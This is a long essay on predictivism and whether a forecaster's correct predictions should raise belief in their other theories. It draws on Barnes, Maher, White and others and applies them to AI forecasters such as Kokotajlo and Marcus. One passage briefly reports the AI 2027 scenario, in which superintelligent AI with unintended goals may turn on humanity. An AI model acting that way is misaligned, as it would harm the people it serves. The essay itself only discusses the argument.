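# Successful Predictions as Evidence About the Predictor Rather Than the Theory

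## The argument from a track record

In a track-record argument, someone holds that a theory deserves more belief because a person who endorses it has forecast well, or less because that person has forecast badly. Such arguments appeal most to readers who cannot easily check the theory, and both sides of the dispute over whether advanced AI endangers humanity now use them. Philosophers of science have long debated a related view, predictivism, which holds that a theory earns more credit for what it predicted than for facts that its author fitted it to.

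The philosopher Eric Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism* (2008), starts with a case in which you have inherited a small fortune, know little about investing, and interview two financial advisors. Each has an account of the forces that move prices and can explain in detail why various investments gained or lost value over the past five years. One gave his account before the five years began, and the other gave hers at the end. Both accounts fit the same prices, yet to many people it seems obvious that the first advisor is the better choice. Barnes traces this preference to a suspicion that the second advisor may have built her account to fit the prices, which the first cannot have done.

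### Prediction, accommodation and two kinds of predictivism

A prediction here means a consequence of a theory that nobody used in building or endorsing the theory, and that later proves true or false. To endorse a theory is to publicly give it a probability high enough that its later success would add to one's credibility. In 1819 the French physicist Augustin Fresnel entered a wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small round disk should have a bright spot at its centre, which seemed absurd. Arago ran the experiment and found the spot. A prediction usually comes before anyone knows the fact, but it doesn't have to. Astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein, but Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, points out that philosophers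 often count it as a prediction of general relativity because Einstein seemingly didn't use it to construct the theory.

Accommodation is fitting a theory to evidence already in hand. Eighteenth-century chemists who believed that burning substances give off a component called phlogiston had to explain why some substances gain weight when they burn. A few proposed that phlogiston has negative weight. This made the theory consistent with the measurements, but even some of its supporters found the explanation unconvincing.

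Weak predictivism holds that prediction matters only as a sign of something else that matters. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober identify this as freedom from overfitting. Measurements contain random error, so a curve that runs exactly through every point fits the error as well as the pattern, and it will tend to predict new points badly. Someone who fits a curve to all the data may overfit without noticing, but a curve that has successfully predicted new points probably does not overfit. However, a reader who can inspect the curve, count its adjustable parameters and work out whether it overfits does not also need to know when it was drawn.

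Strong predictivism holds that the advantage remains even for someone who knows the theory and all its evidence. Barnes illustrates this with a case from Colin Howson. In one version, somebody plots points on a graph and then draws the smoothest curve that fits them, which is bizarrely irregular. In the other, somebody draws the same curve on an empty graph, and the points fall on it when they come in. A strong predictivist who sees both finished graphs, which are identical, still gives more credit to the curve that was drawn first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), which Barnes also wrote, instead defines the strong view as the claim that prediction is intrinsically superior. The two definitions are not equivalent, because an advantage might survive full knowledge of the evidence without being intrinsic, for instance if even experts cannot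 quite see how good their own methods are.

### The paradox

*State of the field* (Douglas and Magnus 2013) illustrates the appeal of predictivism with the case of a scientist who secretly gathers some evidence in her lab, adjusts her theory to fit it, and then predicts that this evidence will turn up, which it does. Most of us will feel that she has cheated, and that this is worse than bad manners. Yet her theory and her evidence are both real. If accommodation were just as good as prediction, she would have lied only about something incidental.

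Not everyone thinks that predicting new phenomena supports a theory more than accommodating known ones. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, Samuel Schindler asked researchers which is better evidence for a theory. New phenomena that the theory correctly predicted were the choice of 54.7% of the 214 natural scientists and the same share of the 86 philosophers of science. Only 36.4% of the 278 social scientists chose them, while 42.5% thought that predicted and known phenomena count the same. In some cases, accommodation is also unobjectionable. If a teacher calculates the average of her pupils' test scores, she builds her claim to fit the scores, and they support it about as well as evidence can support anything.

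Barnes calls predictivism a paradox because anyone who accepts it has to look into the theorist's life as well as the theory. Whether an author built a theory to fit some piece of evidence depends on what he knew at the time and what he was trying to do. Barnes uses the term biographicalism for the view that facts about scientists' lives are relevant to assessing their theories. This view sounds absurd as a description of scientific method, but the preference for the first advisor seems to require it.

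Jarrett Leplin, one of the critics Barnes quotes, objects that what a theorist hoped, expected, knew or intended does "not seem to relate to the epistemic standing of his theory", or not in a way that could justify giving it a pivotal role. George Schlesinger, another, argues that the support a claim gets from evidence depends on what the claim says and what the evidence is, not on accidents such as "the time when someone happened to hit upon the idea". Barnes also takes a practical difficulty from Michael Gardner. Historians often find out what a theorist knew and intended only when they get into the archives, years after working scientists had to decide which programme to back.

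These objections mainly count against strong predictivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation* take Schlesinger to be rejecting the strong versions, and Dellsén thinks the best reason to doubt them may be the "rather mysterious" weight they put on how a hypothesis came into existence. The weak view doesn't need to give origins that weight. An investor who hires the first advisor can agree with Schlesinger that the date doesn't affect how well five years of prices support a given account. She would rather judge the accounts directly, but she may find both too hard to judge and so take the date as a clue to which of them somebody has fudged.

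### From a correct forecast to a more probable theory

A track-record argument leans on biography harder than this. The first advisor's account implied the very price changes that bore it out, so those prices support the account directly, whatever they may also reveal about him. With a public forecaster the successes often concern something else. A person may forecast the growth of the chip industry correctly and also hold a theory about human extinction that implied nothing either way about chips. Any support the theory gets from the success has to pass through the person, and it does so by four links:

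1. The forecast came true.
2. So the person who made it is reliable, meaning that their way of choosing theories or forecasts gives them a good chance of being right.
3. So they are reliable on this other question.
4. So their theory about it is more probable.

Each "so" in the argument is a matter of degree, and a reader can accept one and doubt the next. The advisor who correctly predicted five years of share prices may have been lucky, or he may know a lot about shares and nothing about houses. If he is also good at predicting house prices, his theory of why they move becomes somewhat more plausible, but how plausible it is overall depends on how plausible it was before he endorsed it.

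Barnes and Roger White, a fellow predictivist, both hold that a successful prediction is evidence first in favor of the person who made it. White takes it as a sign that the person's choice of theory aimed reliably at the truth. Barnes takes it to confirm the background beliefs (the wider views about the world and about method) that led the person to endorse the theory. It is less clear that people usually have good grounds for reasoning this way. Clark Glymour, reviewing Barnes's *The Paradox of Predictivism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, had no doubt that our view of a theory depends heavily on our view of those who endorse or reject it, but he thought a great deal of this was "sheer crowd following".

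Among writers who warn of AI risk, the usual example is Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. In that scenario AI systems speed up AI research until they reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, and may then turn on humanity if their goals are not the ones people meant to give them. Scott Alexander, who helped with the writing, opens Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like", whose forecasts the interviewer Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, calls "frighteningly accurate". With all four links written out, the argument is this:

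> Kokotajlo's 2021 essay got the next few years of AI largely right, so his way of forecasting AI is reliable. It should be reliable about superintelligence too, and his theory that superintelligent AI could turn on humanity is therefore more probable.

Alexander himself claims less. He writes that the team has "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time" and offers the scenario as a contribution to the discussion.

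The sceptic's version often features the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In March 2022 he published "Deep learning is hitting a wall", an essay against the idea that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models on more data. "I always knew it couldn't last forever," he wrote of that trend in Fortune (2025). In an interview with Communications of the ACM he described the essay as an explanation of why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can. His argument takes the same form:

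> Marcus warned in 2022 that scaling would hit a wall, and diminishing returns followed, so his way of judging AI is reliable. It should be reliable about general intelligence too, so his theory that scaling will not achieve it is more probable.

People also use a predictor's failed predictions as a reason to doubt later ones. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, cited the failed 2024 forecast as a reason to distrust the new one, along with some reasons unrelated to Musk's record, such as the tendency of current systems to make things up.

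### Bayes's rule in odds form

"More probable" is vague, and a piece of elementary probability makes it less so. Odds are another way of writing a probability: if one advisor in ten is reliable, the odds that an advisor picked at random is reliable are 1 to 9. Bayes's rule gives the new odds on a hypothesis $H$ after an observation $E$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

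The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Suppose an advisor has made one successful forecast, and the base rate of reliable advisors in the group he comes from is one in ten. Suppose also that a reliable advisor had a 90% chance of getting this forecast right and an unreliable one had a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives 3 to 9, so the probability that he is reliable is 25%. Of a hundred such advisors, nine of the ten reliable ones and twenty-seven of the ninety unreliable ones succeed, so nine of the thirty-six successful advisors are reliable, which is again 25%.

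The success has raised the probability that he is reliable from 10% to 25%, but he is still probably unreliable. If the forecast had been so easy that an unreliable advisor also had a 90% chance of getting it right, the likelihood ratio would have been 1 and the odds would not have changed. The 25% is the probability that the advisor is reliable, not the probability that his theory of prices is true. The theory has its own prior odds, and updating them requires a separate likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable it is that a person with his record would endorse the theory if it is true than if it is false.

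## What a correct forecast shows about the forecaster

Before inferring that a successful forecaster is reliable, a reader has to judge how likely it is that the forecaster just got lucky. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, describes a case in which almost everyone rules out luck. Someone tosses a seemingly normal coin 99 times, and the results look random. One subject records each result, then reports all 99 and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. In another version, the subject predicts all 100 tosses before the first one. The first 99 match her predictions exactly, and her last prediction is heads.

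Suppose the two lists are identical. Then the same 99 tosses support the same list, and the only open question is whether the last toss will land heads. The people Maher talked to put the probability at about one half if the list came from the man who recited his notes, and close to one if it came from the woman who called the tosses in advance. They thought he was probably just guessing about the last toss. They concluded that she had some reliable method, without needing to know what it was, because a guesser would not have got 99 tosses right.

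### How many correct calls it takes

Maher assumes for simplicity that a method of calling tosses is either perfect or no better than guessing. If one method in a million is perfect and the rest are guesses, the odds that the predictor has a perfect method start at 1 to 999,999. A perfect method always calls the toss correctly and a guess does so half the time, so each correct call has a likelihood ratio of 2 and doubles the odds.

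| Correct calls in advance | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a perfect method | Probability that the next call is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.5000005 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| 99 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Ten correct yes-or-no forecasts in a row would impress most audiences, but if only one method in a million is perfect and the rest are coin flips, the forecaster is still almost certainly guessing. Among a million methods, about 977 of the guessers would also get all ten right. After twenty forecasts, only about one guesser is likely to still have a perfect record, so the chances that the forecaster has the perfect method are roughly even. After 99, the probability of a lucky streak is far smaller than the one-in-a-million prior probability that the method is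 perfect.

The last column comes from a short formula. If $p$ is the probability that the method is perfect, and $g$ is the chance that a guesser gets the next toss right, then

$$P(\text{next call right}) = p + (1-p)\,g$$

For a fair coin, $g$ is one half. The man with the notes stays in the top row of the table however many results he recites, because he would read them back correctly whether he had a perfect method or none. The likelihood ratio of his 99 correct results is therefore 1, and $p$ stays at one in a million.

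The prior matters as much as the record. Howson (2007), in *Reply to Hudson*, imagines enough computers, each printing a different sequence, that one of them is certain to match all 99 tosses. If that machine had no chance of being able to predict coins beforehand, the match does not raise that chance. The assumption that methods are either perfect or useless matters less, because Maher later dropped it and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, got the same result for methods with any degree of reliability. Evidence for a method that is good but imperfect builds up more slowly. If one method in a million is right 90% of the time and the rest guess, each correct call multiplies the odds that the method is good by 1.8, and twenty correct calls in a row raise the probability to only about 11%.

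Maher also shows that prediction has no advantage if we are already sure that the method is reliable, or sure that it is random, because then we can learn nothing about it from its record. The advantage can also disappear if people with useless methods are more willing than reliable people to commit themselves in advance. Maher thinks Mendeleev's boldness in predicting unknown elements was, if anything, a good sign, but boldness is less obviously a good sign in public forecasters. Take the advisor of the previous section, who had a one in ten chance of being reliable and whose success had a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that unreliable advisors are four times as likely as reliable ones to publish a forecast of this kind. Publishing it then lowers the odds that he is reliable from 1:9 to 1:36, and his success raises them to 3:36. His chance of being reliable is now about 8%, lower than that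 of an advisor picked at random.

Coin tosses also differ from most subjects of forecasting because the next toss is inherently unpredictable. Schindler, following David Harker, therefore doubts that they tell us much about scientific theories, which predict phenomena that are not inherently unpredictable. The difference affects both the prior and the likelihood ratio. Hardly anybody can predict coin tosses, but some people do understand chip manufacturing or share prices, so the prior may be much higher than one in a million. On the other hand, someone with no special insight will often be right about chips too, so a correct forecast may have a likelihood ratio well below 2. Several successes also don't always count as separate evidence. Three independent forecasts with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would raise the probability that the advisor has special insight from 10% to 75%. If all three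 followed from a single guess that prices would rise, they might be little better as evidence than one forecast.

### White's archer

The coin case makes it plausible that success is evidence of reliability, but it does not explain very well why accommodation isn't. Roger White offered an explanation in 2003, starting from the failure of a simpler argument that many people find convincing. In that argument, only a theory's truth can explain why it fits some datum, unless the theorist built it to fit, in which case the way she built it explains the fit.

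As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, this argument mistakenly tries to explain why a theory entails a datum. Entailment is a fact of logic and has no cause, so how the theorist worked cannot explain it. Newton's laws would entail the same orbits if nobody had ever thought of them. The theory's truth does not explain the entailment either, because false theories also entail their consequences.

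We do need to explain why the theorist, out of all the theories she might have chosen, selected one that entails the datum. White considers two explanations. She may have designed the theory to entail the datum, or her selection may have been reliably aimed at the truth, meaning roughly that whatever led her to the theory "gave her a good chance of arriving at the truth". Her success is evidence that she was reliably aimed if she did not design the theory to fit, but not if she did, because then she would have ended up with a fitting theory whether or not she was reliably aimed.

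Write "fit" for the fact that she selected a theory that entails the datum. White's argument then comes down to two likelihood ratios:

$$\frac{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{reliable, no design})}{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{unreliable, no design})} > 1 \qquad\qquad \frac{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{reliable, design})}{P(\text{fit} \mid \text{unreliable, design})} = 1$$

Suppose that a share index can end the year in any of ten bands, and that every theory of the market entails one of them. An unreliable theorist picks a theory more or less at random and has a 10% chance of getting the right band. A reliable theorist has an 80% chance of picking the true theory. If she picks a false one, she still has a 10% chance of getting the right band by luck, so her overall chance is 82%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8.2. If one theorist in ten is reliable, getting the band right with a theory that wasn't designed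 to fit the result raises the probability that a theorist is reliable from 10% to about 48%. Suppose instead that she waited until the end of the year and built her theory around the result. She was then certain to get the band right whether or not she was reliable, so the ratio is 1 and the probability that she is reliable stays at 10%.

The ratio for design is exactly 1 only if an unreliable theorist was as likely as a reliable one to build a theory that fit the facts. That is a fair assumption for a single share index, but it may not be for a large and untidy body of facts, because someone who fits them all into a simple theory has probably shown some ability.

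White compares the theorist to an archer, who may be more or less reliable in aiming at the truth. In this analogy, the possible theories are points on a wall. One point is the true theory, and a patch painted around it covers every theory that entails the datum. If an archer who cannot see the patch shoots at the point and lands inside the patch, this is some evidence that she can aim, and the smaller the patch, the better the evidence. If another archer can see the patch and only wants to land somewhere inside it, we learn nothing from his success about how close he would come to the point if he tried to hit it.

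If a theorist designed her theory to fit the data, that explains the fit whether or not she reliably aims at the truth, so the fit doesn't help us find out whether she is reliable. She may still be, since a reliable person can also build a theory to fit. The theory may also be true, like the teacher's average of her pupils' test scores, and finding out that it was designed is no reason to think it false. Design competes only with reliable aim as an explanation of the fit. The theory's truth is not a rival explanation, because truth doesn't by itself make anyone choose a theory, and people have overlooked true theories for centuries. It could influence her choice only through, say, her observations, instruments or reasoning, and if these steered her towards the theory, then her selection was reliably aimed.

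It is usually easy to rule out design when a forecast is public and dated. Neither Kokotajlo nor Marcus can have built his essay around events that came after it. But if the forecast was vague, design becomes possible again, because a sympathetic reader may choose the interpretation that fits the events. White's two explanations also leave out the possibility that someone manipulated or fabricated the data. Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage here, because this is less likely when a theorist has accommodated her data than when she has predicted them. Someone who has announced a result in advance has a reason to want it, and may be able to help bring it about. This is a bigger worry with a scientist who runs her own experiment than with someone who forecasts world chip output, unless the forecaster also decides whether the forecast came true.

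### When anyone can see the pattern

Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's case, making the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads. One subject predicted every toss correctly and another only watched, and both expect the 100th toss to continue the pattern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, our confidence in that prediction then depends little or not at all on which subject we ask. Lange concludes that our greater confidence in the predictor in Maher's original case did not come from the difference between prediction and accommodation as such.

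He thinks it came from how the results are related. A random-looking list of tosses seems to be what philosophers call an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims so unrelated that establishing one gives no support to the others, such as "The sun is made of helium and 17 is a prime number." If the list is like that, 99 correct items are no reason to expect the 100th to be correct. When somebody predicts all 99 in advance, we start to suspect that something we haven't noticed connects them. With the alternating tosses, we have already noticed the connection and don't need successful predictions as evidence of it.

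Maher's own algebra gives much the same result. In the formula above, $g$ is the chance that a person without a method gets the next toss right. After 99 alternating tosses, a reader might put $g$ at 0.99, because a person without a method can follow the pattern too. The man who only watched is then right with a probability of about 0.99. The predictor can't do better than 1, however reliable she is, so her advantage is now at most about 0.01, down from about a half.

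The forecaster's success in Lange's case is still evidence that she is reliable. She predicted that the coin would alternate before anyone had tossed it, which few guessers would have managed, and if the experimenter took out another coin, most of us would want to see her predictions for it. But her reliability hardly matters for the 100th toss of this coin. A forecaster's record adds most support to a theory when readers cannot see for themselves why her forecasts keep coming true.

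Suppose chip prices have fallen by a fifth every year for ten years, as an analyst said they would. A reader who wants to know next year's price barely needs him, because she can extend the trend herself. She may need him if she wants to know when the fall will stop, because the trend can't show her that. His ten successes may be a good reason to trust him about that, depending on how he got them, but they are a poor one if he was only extending the trend himself.

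John Worrall, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), argues that Lange's explanation fails. Syrjänen, in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science* (2022), reports his objection that any set of data can count as non-arbitrary in infinitely many ways, and that which of them we recognise depends on our theories. A table of the positions of Mars looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know Kepler's laws. This is a problem for Lange if arbitrariness is supposed to be a feature of the hypothesis alone. It is less of a problem for a reader who only wants to know how much to rely on a forecaster, because that depends on what the reader can work out without the forecaster.

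### Howson and Franklin's criticism

Maher wanted the coin case to explain a famous episode in chemistry. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements in his table by atomic weight, so that similar properties recurred at intervals. He predicted undiscovered elements to fill gaps in the pattern and described three of them in detail. Chemists had little respect for this method. When John Newlands presented a similar scheme in 1866, somebody asked him whether he had tried putting the elements in alphabetical order. Then a chemist found gallium, which matched one of Mendeleev's descriptions, and confidence in his other predictions rose sharply. Another found scandium, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, four years before the third element, germanium, was found.

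According to Maher, this would be inexplicable if chemists gave no special weight to prediction, because evidence from 64 elements is hardly better than evidence from 62. He thinks chemists had changed their opinion of Mendeleev's method of looking for patterns, which now had two successes. But Douglas and Magnus report that, after much debate, it is still uncertain how far chemists were persuaded by his predictions and how far by the familiar facts that his table accommodated.

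Howson and Franklin (1991), in *Maher, Mendeleev and Bayesianism*, conclude that Maher's arguments do not support his view. They agree with him about the coin example, but reach his result by a shorter argument, which Howson later restated. Let $m$ be the hypothesis that the subject has a reliable method. If the subject called the tosses in advance, the 99 correct calls are certain given $m$ and almost impossible otherwise, so $m$ becomes very probable. If the subject was told the results first, the correct calls are equally probable whether or not $m$ is true, so the probability of $m$ does not change. The likelihood ratios in these two cases correspond to White's.

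They deny, however, that the same reasoning applies to Mendeleev. They say his method was simply his theory, so $m$ has to be the hypothesis that the theory of the periodic table is true. This theory entails that gallium and scandium exist, so their discovery supports it equally whether he proposed it before or after they were found. *Howson on Novel Prediction* (Hudson 2006) quotes a passage in which they attribute the chemists' growing confidence to the lack of any other plausible theory that could account for the elements. They also imagine a Mendeleev who publishes his table only after the discoveries and later reveals that he had worked it out beforehand. In their view, this revelation should not affect how well the elements support the table.

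Hudson replies that Howson and Franklin's own formulas favour prediction in both cases, provided that it was initially improbable that the person had reliable advance knowledge. Howson answers, somewhat heatedly, that Hudson has misread the formulas. They are partly talking about different things. Howson and Franklin are right that the date of Mendeleev's idea doesn't matter if $m$ is the theory, but it matters a great deal if $m$ is the hypothesis that Mendeleev was good at finding theories. A chemist who can judge the table for herself doesn't need the imaginary Mendeleev's revelation. If he then announces an unrelated theory that she cannot judge, though, she has good reason to ask whether he really foresaw gallium. A track-record argument depends on the hypothesis about the person, so this criticism mostly doesn't affect it.

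Maher (1993), in *Howson and Franklin on Prediction*, stood by his analysis but allowed that those who deny the value of prediction may have dimly grasped "a grain of truth". Syrjänen notes that Maher also added the condition that nobody may know beforehand what the method will produce. If Mendeleev's method had been a recipe that anybody could follow, chemists could have followed it after the discovery of gallium and checked whether it led to gallium, so it would not have mattered when Mendeleev first used it. But if the method depended partly on his judgment about which patterns to take seriously, nobody else could repeat it, and the best way to test it was to have him make predictions.

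Another of Howson and Franklin's objections is harder to answer. Maher defines the reliability of a method as the chance that a theory it generates is true. Howson and Franklin think that applying this idea to a particular attempt at theorizing stretches it to "quite impossible lengths". Worrall similarly asks how anyone could tell whether a theorist's reliability was 0.8 rather than 0.6 or 0.2. Anyone can check the coin caller's reliability by counting how many of another thousand calls are right, but Mendeleev produced only one periodic table. Someone who forecasts elections or chip sales every year is more like the coin caller, so a number such as 0.8 means something for her forecasts on those subjects. It is much harder to say what the number would measure for someone's choice of a theory about human extinction.

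### Agent-based theories

Syrjänen calls the accounts of Maher, White and Barnes "agent-based" because in all three, the extra support that prediction gives a theory comes through the theorist. Maher attributes this support to the theorist's method of discovery, White to her aim in selecting the theory, and Barnes to her background beliefs. Syrjänen counts all three as weak predictivists, although White claims that prediction keeps some of its advantage even with full information.

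He contrasts them with "methodological" theories, which trace the advantage of prediction to something that goes wrong in accommodation. Hitchcock and Sober's worry about overfitting is one example. Another is Peter Lipton's worry that a scientist who knows what answer she needs may fudge her theory to produce it, and that even her colleagues may not notice. Deborah Mayo worries similarly about people who search a mass of data for a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance.

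The two kinds of theory disagree about a person who accommodates her data without making any of these mistakes. Suppose an auditor finds no fudging or overfitting in the account of the financial advisor who wrote hers after the five years were over. On a methodological theory, there is then no reason left to discount her account. Hitchcock and Sober go further and argue that if two people use the same safeguard against overfitting, the one who fits her curve to all the data should do better than the one who uses only some and predicts the rest. On an agent-based theory, the advisor who wrote before the five years began still has an advantage. The later advisor's account may be honest and competent, but she has not yet shown that she can pick a good account without knowing the answer.

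This difference matters for track-record arguments. If prediction is valuable only because it rules out overfitting and fudging, a forecaster's success removes those suspicions from the theory that produced the forecast but doesn't support her other theories. Only an agent-based theory attributes the success to something she might bring to another question.

Critics object that scientists do not reason this way. Lipton says they are supposed to evaluate theories, not theorists, and Syrjänen knows of no textbook that tells them to estimate a colleague's reliability from her predictions. Syrjänen cites the physicist Hannes Alfvén, several of whose predictions came true. Other physicists still rejected his programme because they found its basic assumptions unacceptable. But physicists can examine such assumptions for themselves, and people who rely on track records usually can't do this with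 the theory in question.

Worrall finds it odd to involve the theorist at all. He says that someone who correctly predicts nine earthquakes in a row must be working with a good theory of earthquakes, so we may as well credit the theory. That seems right for earthquakes, even if she came across the theory by accident. But a good theory of earthquakes is no reason to believe her about asteroids, so anyone who trusts her asteroid forecasts because of her earthquake record is crediting her rather than the theory.

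## What it shows about the beliefs behind the forecast

A reader who trusts an earthquake forecaster about asteroids must think she has something that helps with both subjects. As Syrjänen explains, Barnes finds Maher's talk of discovery methods too vague and looks to the forecaster's background beliefs instead. Suppose she believes that strain builds up in rock at a steady rate until the rock breaks. Her successful forecasts are then evidence for this belief, which in turn supports other theories that depend on it, perhaps about landslides, but not theories about asteroids.

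### Other people's probabilities as evidence

Barnes wrote his account for epistemic pluralists, who count other people's judgments as evidence, whereas epistemic individualists weigh only the evidence and arguments themselves. *Epistemic pluralism* (Barnes, 2009) starts with two bookmakers. John studies both teams' strengths and weaknesses and gives the Dallas Cowboys a 50% chance of winning their next game. He then learns that Trish, whose opinion on such things he respects, has put their chance at 1%. An individualist would go over the teams again and, if he found nothing new, stay at 50%. A pluralist would suspect that Trish knows something he doesn't, such as an injury, and would lower his figure before finding out what it is.

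Barnes contrasts this with the philosopher John Earman's view that it is fundamental to science "that opinions be evidence-driven" and not driven by other people's opinions. The two views differ less than they seem to if Trish's odds are themselves evidence about the Cowboys. Scientists also have reason to consult each other when they don't know all the relevant evidence or are unsure what some of it shows. Someone who cannot assess a theory at all has little choice but to be a pluralist about it, but must still decide whom to listen to and how much.

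### Endorsing a theory and building one

Barnes's test for novelty, which he calls endorsement novelty, is whether a theorist used a fact in endorsing her theory. Most predictivists ask whether she used it in building the theory. Barnes thinks this is the wrong question, because a reader who relies on her judgment wants to know why she believes the theory, which may have little to do with where she got it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that a known consequence N of a theory T is a novel confirmation of T relative to a person if that person publicly gives T an endorsement-level probability on evidence that includes no observations supporting N. For Barnes, an endorsement-level probability must be at least as high as the reader's own probability for T.

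The two tests can give different results. Poisson had not seen the bright spot when he derived it from Fresnel's theory, but he did not endorse the theory, so Arago's discovery of the spot did not count in favor of Poisson's beliefs about light. Conversely, if a chemist takes a theory from a dream or a dead colleague's notebook and then endorses it for good reasons, its later successes count in her favor. Barnes sees this as an advantage, because philosophers traditionally hold that how someone discovers a theory is irrelevant to how well the evidence supports it. Another advantage is that endorsement comes in degrees. Someone who gives a theory a 90% probability has predicted its consequences more firmly than someone who gives it 60%.

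Barnes also imagines a theorist whose theory has correctly predicted a new fact, although she does not endorse it and expects its other predictions to fail. He thinks we should believe her. David Harker does not share this intuition and suggests that we might instead conclude that the theory is right in some respects and wrong in others. Harker may well be right about the theory, but the success hardly belongs on the theorist's record if she never endorsed the theory. Similarly, an analyst who publishes five scenarios for the chip market without giving any of them a probability has not endorsed any, even if one comes true in detail.

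### Virtuous and unvirtuous endorsers

Barnes calls endorsers virtuous if the probabilities they announce fit their evidence and background beliefs. Virtue in this sense means coherence, so a virtuous endorser can still be badly wrong. An unvirtuous endorser might announce 80% for a theory because his colleagues or employer expect him to support it, when his own evidence and beliefs warrant only 30%.

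Accommodators are more open than predictors to the suspicion that they endorsed a theory under pressure rather than for good reasons. When a theory already fits all the known facts, someone under pressure can easily support it, and readers cannot tell from the fit whether his reasons were good. The same pressure could make a forecaster announce too high a probability, but it would not make the forecast come true. Barnes (2009), in *A paradox resolved*, acknowledges that other philosophers have described something similar, notably Lipton in his work on fudging. Not everyone objects to such fitting. When Schindler asked natural scientists about hypotheses meant to save a theory from refutation, 26.2% said that theorists should never use them, while 54.2% would allow them in certain circumstances.

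Barnes claims more originality for his argument about virtuous endorsers. He thinks prediction keeps an advantage even if everyone involved is honest and has worked out the probabilities correctly.

He also distinguishes two meanings of "weak predictivism". In what he calls thin predictivism, prediction merely tends to go together with some good feature of theories, and scientists may look for that feature directly. In tempered predictivism, they treat the fact that somebody predicted the evidence as a sign of the feature. A track-record argument relies on its audience doing this, so it needs more than a correlation between prediction and good theories.

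### The two roots of the advantage

Among virtuous endorsers, Barnes finds two roots of the predictor's advantage, the act of predicting and the success of the prediction. Someone who endorses T before anyone has observed N must have some other reason for doing so, which Barnes calls R and takes to consist of background beliefs. A reader who finds the predictor credible can raise her own probability for T without knowing what R is, just as John can change his odds without knowing what Trish has heard. When N then turns out to be true, this confirms R, and R in turn supports T more strongly. An accommodator may have endorsed T only because of N, so his reader has no grounds for thinking that he has an R, and the discovery of N did not test one.

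The economist John Maynard Keynes had noticed part of this in 1921. He wrote that a hypothesis proposed in advance usually has some ground in what people already know, and that this ground, added to the new data, makes the hypothesis stronger. He concluded that the special virtue of prediction is "altogether imaginary", since a lucky guess would gain nothing from coming first. This is a good argument for readers who can see and weigh the prior grounds, but Barnes is concerned with those who cannot, for whom the announcement may be the only sign that any grounds exist.

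### Eva, Peter and Alex

Barnes supports his view with two thought experiments. In each, an evaluator, Eva, meets either Peter, who endorses T without relying on any observation of N, or Alex, whose endorsement relies partly on having observed N. Barnes wants the two men to be otherwise as similar as possible, and he arranges this in two ways. In one experiment, he gives them the same likelihood ratio, so both men consider N equally strong evidence for T. Peter starts out more confident in T, so he also ends up more confident. In the other experiment, both men end up with the same probability for T, so N has to be stronger evidence for Alex than for Peter. Barnes proves that in both experiments Eva should give T a higher probability if she has met Peter.

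For example, let T be the theory that house prices depend mainly on how much banks will lend, and let N be a fall in prices after regulators tighten the lending rules. T entails N, and if T is false, prices still have a 25% chance of falling, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Peter believes that most buyers borrow as much as they can, so he gives T a probability of 60% before prices fall. Alex doesn't have that belief and would have given T 20%. The fall raises Peter's odds from 3:2 to 12:2 (86%) and Alex's from 1:4 to 4:4 (50%). If 50% counts as an endorsement, Alex now endorses T too.

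Eva has the same evidence as Alex, so she starts at 20%. When she hears Peter's 60%, she infers that he has some reason R and gives R a 50% chance of being true. She thinks T has a probability of 60% if R is true and 20% if it isn't, so her own probability for T rises to 40%. Then prices fall, which had a probability of 70% if R is true and 40% if it isn't. This likelihood ratio of 1.75 raises her probability for R from 50% to 64%, and her probability for T ends at 73%. If she had met Alex instead of Peter, she would have ended at 50%, because his probability is the same as the one she would have worked out herself.

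In the other experiment Alex also ends at 86%. To get there from 20% he needs a likelihood ratio of 24, so he must believe that prices had only about a 4% chance of falling if T is false. Suppose Eva again gives his belief an even chance of being true.

| Whom Eva meets | His probability for T before N | Likelihood ratio of N for him | His probability for T after N | Eva's probability for T after N |
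|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peter (both experiments) | 60% | 4 | 86% | 73% |
| Alex, same likelihood ratio as Peter | 20% | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Alex, same final probability as Peter | 20% | 24 | 86% | 63% |

Peter and Alex now agree completely about T, yet Eva gives it 73% after meeting Peter and only 63% after meeting Alex. The explanation lies in how strongly each man's beliefs led him to expect N. Because T entails N, Bayes's rule gives

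$$P(N) = \frac{P(T)}{P(T \mid N)}$$

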